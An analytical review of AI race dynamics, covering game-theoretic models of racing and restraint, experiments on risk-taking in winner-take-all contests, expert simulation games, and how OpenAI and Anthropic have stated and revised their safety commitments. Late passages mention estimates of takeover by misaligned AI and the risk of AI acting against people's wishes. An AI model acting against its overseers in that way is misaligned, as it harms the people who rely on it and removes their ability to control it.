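In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share for the whole transition, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety progresses at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

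What can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make all-out racing as unattractive as it is under the actual rate, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or a joint slow pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | A joint slow pace, but not permanent all-out racing |

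Between the limits, both firms would be better off at the slow pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows to a safe pace until a rival that always races catches up, and then races too. The leader ends up with 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety. If the rival also slowed down after catching up, the leader would do better by slowing down than by racing from the start. Both firms can keep to the slow pace because each knows that speeding up would set off a race.

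A bigger winner-take-all prize doesn't rule out cooperation, but it does make a bad equilibrium harder to escape. Suppose the hazard is constant above the safe level, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. If a rival's progress becomes more harmful and β rises to 1.8, the lower limit drops to 0.1 and the upper one stays at 1. Racing side by side now earns the firms very little, so they can sustain a slow pace at much lower levels of danger, but racing is still possible everywhere below the upper limit. If the reward for a firm's own progress rises as well, say to α = 4 with β = 3, the limits are 0.5 and 2, and all-out racing can persist at twice the danger.

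In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts everyone, so the size of the loss cancels out when each player compares moving first with moving second, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that greater danger favours a slow pace, because a firm in their model can reduce the total danger by holding back if its rival does too. Someone who thinks a rival will build the dangerous system anyway doesn't have this reason to wait.

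Cooperation on a slow pace is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. When new capabilities become visible only after a delay, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the intermediate range of danger, firms can sustain cooperation only if the delay is short enough. At high danger they can sustain it whatever the delay, and at low danger they can't even without one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would be useful now, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that they haven't released.

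Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made a race more dangerous, while here it helps. In their model, teams learn how close the race is but can't respond to each other's precautions. A firm with time to respond can make its restraint depend on its rival's. This second situation is probably closer to that of AI companies, which release several models a year and can change their plans between releases. It would describe them less well if an intelligence explosion ended the race before anyone could react.

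Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds trust to the problem. In this model, the danger comes from developing new technology, and a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops, both stop at or before a definite point. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow, because the rival no longer gains enough from going further to justify the danger. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

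Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. With little trust, every equilibrium then ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or never. Detecting more quickly whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Only very fast detection makes stopping early worthwhile again. A company that publicly insists the first to arrive will win everything could do harm by persuading rivals that it would never stop.

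### More developers and higher stakes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of disaster once AGI arrives rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, this is because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

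Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because the firms spend enough of the extra resources on precautions. If there are more firms than that, the risk rises. Restricting compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry of a few firms that still expect to gain from AGI, but reduce it in an industry of many firms.

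Gan agrees that more developers make a race more dangerous overall, though for a different reason. In his model, each new developer brings its own compute rather than sharing a fixed stock. If adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace, two developers put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in the maximum of 95 per cent. If each new developer adds its own hazard, the share of compute going to capability research can fall as the number of developers grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculated.

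The three models differ most on voluntary restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly makes its rivals slow down too, and that all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, a pledge by every developer to keep to the common pace would collapse because each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep such a pledge without outside enforcement, but only if the danger is high enough and they can see cheating in time. The disagreement is largely about whether a developer can bind itself, or can notice and respond when a rival speeds up. Better monitoring could therefore help voluntary restraint work, but repeating that racing is dangerous probably wouldn't.

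### When a winner-take-all prize is dangerous

A prize for arriving first does the most harm when rivals are close enough for a little extra speed to decide who wins. If the leader is far ahead and everyone knows it, the leader has time for precautions and the others may give up. The harm also depends on developers having to give up some safety to go faster. If a developer could use the same methods to make its AI both more capable and easier to control, hurrying would be much less harmful.

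The risk also depends on who bears the consequences. In Gan's model, making each developer count all the harm it causes cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent, with the prize unchanged. Legal liability could make developers count more of the harm from accidents that courts and companies survive, but it wouldn't do much to prevent a catastrophe that bankrupted or killed everyone who might have to pay.

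A developer's view of its rivals may be the hardest of these conditions to change. Even a developer willing to accept a common rule will race if it thinks that others won't slow down, that it couldn't detect their cheating, and that second place is worthless. It can do so without being greedy or indifferent to disaster. If it considers itself more careful than its rivals, it can even see racing as the responsible choice, and several developers can each believe this about themselves at the same time.

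## Experiments and simulation games on racing

Race models assume that developers work out their best move, but real people often don't. Researchers have tested parts of the theory by paying volunteers to compete in simplified races, and others have had experts act out AI races in role-playing games. None of these studies varied what participants believed about whether a lead would last, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of such beliefs.

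### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closest to reproducing an AI race. They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more each round, 2 to 2.4 units compared with 0.6 to 1 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

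Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 per cent chance.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 each in the 60 per cent version and 7 in the 90 per cent version. But a player whose rival always chose Safe would win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the 90 per cent version, that would raise the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

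Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both versions, and 64 per cent of the time in a 10 per cent version that the researchers added later. But 69 per cent of the people in the 10 per cent version were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

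They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.640 in one of the two full regressions and 0.607 in the other, which also took account of the participant's first choice. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and had an average position in the race, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8 to 1.9, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. In a third regression, which allowed some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). People probably did react to their opponents, but it is unclear how strongly.

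### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The regression results are more complicated than the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. The table shows how a one-step lead changed the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, calculated by adding the published coefficients. A negative number means leaders were more cautious.

| Choices in the previous round | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
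|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Only the opponent Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Only the participant Unsafe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Leaders were clearly more cautious only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result is statistically significant in just one of the two regressions (p = 0.048, and 0.113 in the other). The effect of being ahead depended on the participant's own last choice (p = 0.011 and 0.016). After choosing Unsafe, leaders tended to choose it again, though the paper doesn't report whether these positive effects differ significantly from zero. In the simpler regressions, which average over all four situations, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

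Researchers also can't use this game to separate the effect of a player's position from the player's habits. Everyone moves at least one step a round, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. Some people may like Unsafe, get ahead by choosing it and keep choosing it. Controlling for their first choice removes only part of this problem. To measure how being ahead affects people's choices, an experimenter has to assign leads at random or let luck decide them.

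The experiment is even weaker evidence about winner-take-all beliefs. The winner received 100 units in every version, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful if second place had paid well. No lead was permanent before the race ended, either. A player half a step behind could draw level in one round by choosing Unsafe while the leader chose Safe. Players who chose Unsafe also endangered only themselves, whereas a disaster caused by one AI developer could harm all the others. The participants were members of the public playing for a bonus of at most £5, and they had no company, staff or reputation to protect.

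### Contests that change the prize

Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2019), in *Grind or Gamble?*, varied the prize scheme. Participants could invest in raising their average performance or in making it more variable, which raises the chance of both outstanding and terrible results. When the winner took everything, they invested substantially in variability. A scheme with three levels of prize limited this, but imperfectly, because participants were slow to change their behaviour. In an earlier version, Andersson and colleagues reported that penalising only one loser produced high average performance with little variability, and that participants liked this scheme best.

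This is direct evidence that people gamble more when only first place wins a prize. It supports the prediction that sharing the prize would make a race safer, if developers treat precautions the way these participants treated variability. They might not, because a gamble in the experiment could lower a participant's own score, while taking fewer precautions can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

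*Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) compared betting in a winner-take-all contest with betting outside one. In each of nine rounds, 280 Norwegian students each received 100 units and decided how much to bet on a lottery. They had a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times their bet, and otherwise lost it. Some students kept what they earned. Others competed in groups of three, where the student with the most units at the end won 600 kroner and the other two got only a small participation fee.

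| | Average bet, own earnings | Average bet, winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| Bets and results every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| Bets and results every three rounds | 59.1 | 54.7 |

The winner-take-all contest increased risk-taking only among students who bet and saw results every round. It seems to have made the other groups slightly more cautious, at least in the first six rounds. The students who saw results less often also had to fix their bets for three rounds at a time, so the experiment doesn't show which of these two differences mattered. In the published version (2014), Eriksen and Kvaløy describe the link between frequent evaluation and risk-taking in contests as only a tendency.

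Students who had fallen behind gambled more. In the contests with results every round, they bet 68.2 units on average, while leaders bet 47.2. These contests give better evidence about the effect of position than the AI race experiment, because a lottery helped decide who was ahead in them. The result also fits the theory, in which a leader protects the lead and a follower needs luck to catch up.

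In a second study, *No guts, no glory*, the same researchers (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) designed a contest in which betting nothing was the best strategy, whatever the opponents did and however much a player enjoyed risk. They gave each of 192 students 100 units to bet on a lottery with a one in five chance of success. Whoever had the most units after the draw won a cash prize. A student who bet nothing while three opponents bet something would win whenever all three lost, which happens 51 per cent of the time.

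Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 17.8 units with two players and 36.7 with four. It rose to about 50 when the four players also learned the winner's total after each round. In the first round of the contests with this feedback, only about one student in ten bet nothing. Many students improved with practice, but those who kept betting tended to bet more over time. A high winning total in one round also led the others to bet more in the next, although the winner had usually just been lucky.

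The effect of adding players is less certain than these averages suggest. The prize doubled from 50 to 100 kroner along with the number of players, so the larger prize may explain part of the increase. The effect of learning the winner's total doesn't have this problem. It suggests that seeing a rival succeed by taking risks can make people take more risks themselves, even when this lowers their chances of winning. If developers behave similarly, they might see a bold rival win by luck and wrongly conclude that they would lose by being cautious.

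### Whether followers give up

Patent-race experiments measure how much people invest, which is closer to speed than to recklessness. In theory, a leader should invest more than a follower, and a follower who is far enough behind should lose heart. Zizzo's (2002) test of Harris and Vickers's model found little support for these predictions. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, as predicted, but this may only reflect a general tendency of players to invest more the more progress they had made.

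*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* gives the theory more support. In this experiment, some players started level and others as leader or follower, so position did not depend only on what players had done earlier. Players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they followed. Those who started behind were also less likely to win.

Together, the two experiments suggest that followers sometimes invest less but do not reliably drop out, so a leader still has a reason to hurry.

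In the second experiment, players also invested more after knowledge had spilled over between rivals in the previous round. In Gan's model, by contrast, complete and immediate publication of research would slow the race. Both results could be right, since partial spillovers may make a player's own research more productive while still leaving something to win. More openness therefore may not always slow a race.

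### Role-playing games with experts

Simulation games let participants negotiate, spy on one another and ask a government for help, which laboratory experiments usually don't allow. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game with cards and dice that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Participants play as states, such as the United States and China, or as AI developers, such as Alphabet and Baidu. According to Axios, the project supports the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

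Facilitators who had run 43 of these games over four years reported that races were destabilising and that cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. Players frequently reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The facilitators based these conclusions on their own experience of the games and had no comparison group that played without a race. They also set the rules, including how dangerous it was to hurry, so any disasters among players who hurried are weak evidence that hurrying is as dangerous in the real world.

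Agreements in these games are more interesting evidence, because players decide for themselves whether to propose and keep them. But an afternoon's game differs from real politics, because participants know that nobody will lose a job or an election over a bad deal, and many come because they already worry about AI.

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, described in *"Day After" AGI Games*, mainly to prepare officials and industry leaders for crises. In the exercises covered by *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants receive a scenario about an acute threat to American security or the economy and discuss it with someone playing the National Security Advisor. This format can reveal options that planners have missed, but it can't show whether believing a lead would be permanent makes developers race, because the organisers choose the crisis.

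### What a direct test would look like

The experiments match the models most closely on how people respond to rivals. People gamble when they are behind and luck could let them catch up, invest heavily when they are level, and tend to take risks when a rival does. This last pattern gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's idea that developers could sustain a slow pace by reacting to each other, because people who copy a rival's risky choices may also copy its cautious ones.

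Behaviour differs most from the models when the danger grows. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When success strongly influences which strategies spread, Unsafe choices almost disappear at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but real participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model fitted their behaviour best when success had very little influence and random variation was high. Developers have more time to think than volunteers with two minutes for each choice, but this result is a reason to doubt that greater danger alone will slow a race.

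To test directly whether believing in a permanent lead makes players race, an experimenter would have to change only what players expect. Suppose two groups play the race with safe and unsafe options. The first group is told that in three out of four games, whoever is ahead after round five can never be overtaken, and the second is told that this is true in one out of four. Both groups are told the truth, but players don't find out which kind of game they are in until round five ends. The rules are identical for the first five rounds, so if the first group chooses Unsafe more often in those rounds, the belief is the cause.

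Detecting an effect as large as the difference between the 10 and 60 per cent versions of the existing experiment would require about 140 people in each group, and somewhat more because partners influence each other. In another version, a setback for either player could wipe out both players' earnings, which would be closer to the danger that worries AI researchers.

The experimenter could also let each pair vote beforehand on a binding rule requiring both to choose Safe. People who expect the lead to be permanent might race harder without the rule but be more willing to vote for it, since they have more to lose by coming second.

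## What developers have said and planned about being first

Nobody has run such an experiment on the leaders of AI companies, but their documents and budgets give some idea of what they believe. Statements that a lead would last are the weakest evidence, since executives know that investors, officials and rivals are listening. Plans that depend on a lasting lead are better evidence. Spending that makes sense mainly if a lead would last would be better still, although most spending has several motives.

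In documents published up to August 2026, the strongest language about lasting leads is about countries rather than companies. Anthropic's pitch deck is still the clearest example of a developer claiming that some companies could get too far ahead for the rest to catch up.

### Staying ahead of China

In its May 2026 essay about the year 2028, Anthropic argued that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". It reasoned that more chips allow more experiments. Anthropic cited a projection that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It thought people would very likely look back on 2026 as the year American AI had its chance to break away.

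Anthropic does not seem to use "durable" to mean permanent. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, but China matches the best American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

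In the essay, Anthropic also proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and exports of American AI. It would have reason to want these measures even if the lead were temporary, because it expects whoever is ahead in the next few years to set the rules and norms for AI. The proposals therefore show that Anthropic thinks a lead of a year or two would be very valuable, which is a weaker belief than the one in the pitch deck.

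Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more dramatic comparison in mid-2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If the swordsmen lived around 1450, each year of lead in AI would equal about 160 years of ordinary military progress. That is faster than the top of the range Kokotajlo assumed, 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is about the size of a capability gap, not whether the follower could close it. China was only about four to eight months behind at the time. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to outsiders, and invite more countries to join if they meet the group's standards.

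Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to the full claim in a series of essays in June 2024. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. He thought a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the country behind might never recover. He also expected that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces, which Fearon gives good reasons to doubt.

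Aschenbrenner also used this belief to argue against a treaty. If a few months' lead decides everything, a country gains enormously by secretly breaking an agreement, so he expected any agreement to be unstable. The belief can therefore make a shared rule both more attractive and harder to keep. His essays show what one well-informed person thought, but he had left OpenAI by then and wasn't describing its plans.

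Developers sometimes fear Chinese competitors in a way they don't fear American ones. In early 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that until recently only three to five companies could produce frontier models, all of them American. DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match their engineering, which he said worried him. He already had several American competitors, so the worry was about who might control the technology as well as about competition.

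### Falling behind another company

The heads of the other large developers have mostly talked about the danger of being late. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was much greater than the risk of spending too much, partly because Google could use surplus data centres for something else. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be worse if superintelligence arrived early. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told an audience of young founders in June 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he worked on it, so he would rather take part than watch.

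Of these remarks, Zuckerberg's comes closest to expressing a belief in a lasting lead, since he was willing to waste a vast sum to avoid being out of position. But none of the three said that a company that fell behind could never catch up. Musk started xAI in 2023, when OpenAI was already clearly ahead, which would be a strange decision if he thought early leads were permanent. But he may have thought the chance to join was about to disappear.

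Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (Euronews, 2026). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. His remark about the prospect of controlling AI is close to the claim that believing in a permanent lead makes developers race, and he has watched the competition from the inside. It is less informative about how long a lead would last. In *Our principles*, a statement published the same month, Altman (2026) warned that "a small handful of companies" might control superintelligence, which suggests that he doesn't take a single winner for granted.

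Amodei published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He predicted that the commercial race between companies would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the danger of AI acting against people's wishes (quoted by thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). He worried that companies might save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping to make biological weapons. He also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help (quoted by Lockwood).

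Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a way to slow it slightly. Quartz took him to mean that the prize is too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. thezvi accused him of committing himself to racing by saying others will go ahead regardless.

This argument doesn't depend on the claim that leads become permanent, and is partly in tension with it. If rivals would build the same AI almost as soon, they must be close behind, and stopping would achieve little whether or not the winner stayed ahead. A developer could accept this argument and not mind coming second. The two claims are compatible if leads are short now but will become permanent once AI does the research. Amodei may well believe this, since he expects research feedback to become very strong.

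He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. He thought this had real commercial costs. A few months after the delay, Anthropic told investors that the best developers of 2025/26 would be impossible to catch.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

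In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

A developer that keeps this promise cares more about a good outcome than about who achieves it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, its *e* would be close to zero with respect to any rival it trusts, so the rival could be more careful. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is trustworthy and how likely that rival is to succeed. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are nearly level, because none of them is clearly going to succeed first.

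Altman's principles of April 2026 do not include the Charter's promise. He wrote instead that there would probably be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI (2026) said in June that these principles guided its work. The Charter was still on its website that month, so OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, but the promise no longer seems to be part of its working strategy. The newer wording could cover a joint slowdown, which the old promise did not, but it does not oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone.

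### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision soon after OpenAI announced it.

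The reasoning behind OpenAI's rule is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another. This doesn't depend on a belief in lasting leads, and a rival's being ahead would not by itself trigger the rule. The rule could still lower standards across the industry. Suppose five developers have equally strict safeguards and a sixth releases a dangerous model with weak ones. If the other five had all adopted OpenAI's rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above the sixth's, unless it judged that this would add to the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide on safeguards and a board committee oversees them, so no outsider has to agree.

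In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, the company was rewriting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability.

OpenAI's behaviour that month is evidence that a developer can slow down in a close race. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused its internal work on Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security standards. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Constantin says the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. If OpenAI needs a fifth more compute for the same work, and compute grows fourfold a year, the monitoring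 sets it back by about a month and a half.

Someone who thought a few weeks could decide everything would have found this pause very hard to accept. OpenAI may have thought that a short delay would do it little harm, or that another escape would hurt it more. The delay doesn't seem to have set it back much, since Astra led Epoch AI's index in September.

### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more than OpenAI's framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026) replaced it in version 3.0, published on 24 February.

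The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Its promises to delay now depend on where its competitors stand and concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to continue accelerating.

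| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model? | Strong evidence that all competitors near this level are careful? | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| No | Yes | To delay until its precautions match or exceed theirs |
| No | No | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

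In a separate provision, Anthropic commits to trying to match any competitor's clearly better safety measure if it can do so at similar cost, though this may not involve delaying anything. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

The last row of the table describes the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell whether any is. The race models predict the most danger in this case, and Anthropic promises the least for it in its policy. This may be the present situation. Anthropic says it has passed the threshold for AI speeding up research, but OpenAI is so close that there isn't clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

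Anthropic says the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

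This is the best documentary evidence that competition has weakened a safety promise. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. But competition was probably not the only reason Anthropic weakened the promise. Amodei complains in his mid-2026 essay that fixed lists of requirements can lead a company to spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that turn out not to matter. Anthropic also admits that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead.

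The explanation relies on part of the claim about lasting leads, because it is much stronger if falling behind is hard to reverse. If a company that paused for three months could catch up three months later, it would not lose its place in safety research for long. The promise in the first row, however, assumes that a lead can run out, because Anthropic would stop delaying when its lead was no longer significant.

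### Using a lead to pay for caution

People who worry about AI but build it anyway often argue that a responsible developer should get ahead, then use its lead to make its most advanced AI safe before going further. This argument, reflected in the first row of the table, has some force because researchers can learn things from a powerful model that they can't learn from its weaker predecessors, and a developer that is behind can't make the leader wait.

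A leader could use its lead to stop for a few months. Alternatively, it could continue at its rival's pace and put the rest of its compute into safety. With 11 times its rival's compute, it could match the rival's capability research with 9 per cent of its chips and use the other 91 per cent for safety. Aschenbrenner favoured this kind of plan for the United States. He thought a two-year lead would allow a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead would allow none.

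Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that a short lead would help much less than Amodei's January essay implies. In his response to the essay, he put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) at about 40 per cent. Even in an optimistic case where Anthropic had a three-month lead, he thought the chance would be around 20 per cent. He expected it to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years that was used well, though he gave no number and doubted that anyone would have such a lead. He made these judgments before METR's report led him to expect faster progress.

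His main reason is that current methods would probably fail on AI far more capable than people, and automated research could produce such AI quickly. He also doubts that a compute advantage would buy much time at that stage. If a research step takes two weeks with all of a developer's chips, it would take no more than ten weeks with a fifth of them, even if speed fell in proportion to compute. He adds that the most capable attackers could end the lead by stealing the model.

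Every developer that considers itself responsible can reason in the same way. Suppose two companies are each on course to build a dangerous model in 24 months. If one hurries and finishes in 21, it has three months to work on safety before the other catches up. If both hurry, both finish in 21 months, neither has a lead, and everyone has three months less to prepare. Hurrying makes sense for each company if the other keeps to its original schedule, but neither has much reason to expect that.

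A lead over China is also different from a lead over the nearest rival. Anthropic warns in its 2028 essay that if American and Chinese developers were nearly even, companies would be pressured to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The same pressure exists between American companies, which are closer to each other than to China. Anthropic can't use eight months of the American lead for safety work, because OpenAI is less than three months behind it.

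A government could slow every American developer at once. Amodei's mid-2026 proposals would partly do this by requiring independent testers to examine every model above a certain amount of compute and letting the government block those that posed unacceptable risks. The difficulty is how China would react. Greenblatt thinks that Amodei's talk of using AI to weaken authoritarian governments gives those governments a reason to race harder and makes agreements less likely.

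Anthropic has provided one small example of how a developer uses a lead. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, some of which used the time to fix security flaws. But nothing in METR's public findings suggests that the company slowed its research while it was ahead. Anthropic used its lead to release the model more carefully, which is useful but much less than the benefit claimed for being first.

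### What the spending reveals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed far more money to compute than they were earning at the time. Altman admits in his principles that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks odd. He attributes it to a belief in "universal prosperity", which requires a great deal of cheap AI for everyone. A chief executive would probably give a reason like this whatever his motives, but it shows that enormous spending can be explained without a desire to beat rivals.

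A developer could justify such spending with only a weak belief in a permanent lead, or with none. Suppose that a cluster costs $50 billion and will earn $40 billion from ordinary sales, and that permanent first place is worth $1 trillion. If the cluster raises the developer's chance of winning that prize by one percentage point, the increase is worth $10 billion, which covers the shortfall. A developer that saw only a 10 per cent chance that such a prize existed would still buy the cluster if it raised the chance of winning an existing prize by ten points. If ordinary sales would bring in $60 billion, the developer would have reason to buy without believing in a prize.

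Large budgets are therefore weak evidence of strong belief. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled within months of the company announcing its $50 billion building programme, so an accurate sales forecast would have largely justified the programme, even though it looked like a bet on something extraordinary at the time.

Developers' sales to each other are more revealing. SpaceXAI and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power. Helping a leading competitor would be reckless if either company were sure that the first developer to make the leap would shut everyone else out for good. They may think that several developers can win. SpaceXAI may also have decided that it was unlikely to win soon and that the rent would help it compete later. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would share in Anthropic's success.

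### Separating the belief from other motives

Developers have many reasons to hurry besides the prospect of a permanent lead. A better model brings in customers straight away. Investors want growth, and Amodei has said in an interview that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him when he proposed even slight restrictions. Ambitious researchers want to work on the best models, and Anthropic expects the world's top talent to keep moving to wherever the frontier is. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company would have these reasons to stay near the front even if it expected to lose and regain first place every few months.

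The motives do predict somewhat different behaviour.

| Motive | What would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Belief in a permanent lead | Developers speed up when leads look more lasting, even if expected sales stay the same |
| Revenue | Spending follows customer demand, and most new chips go to serving customers |
| Investors | Developers bring releases forward when they need to raise money |
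| Talent | Developers speed up after losing researchers to a rival |
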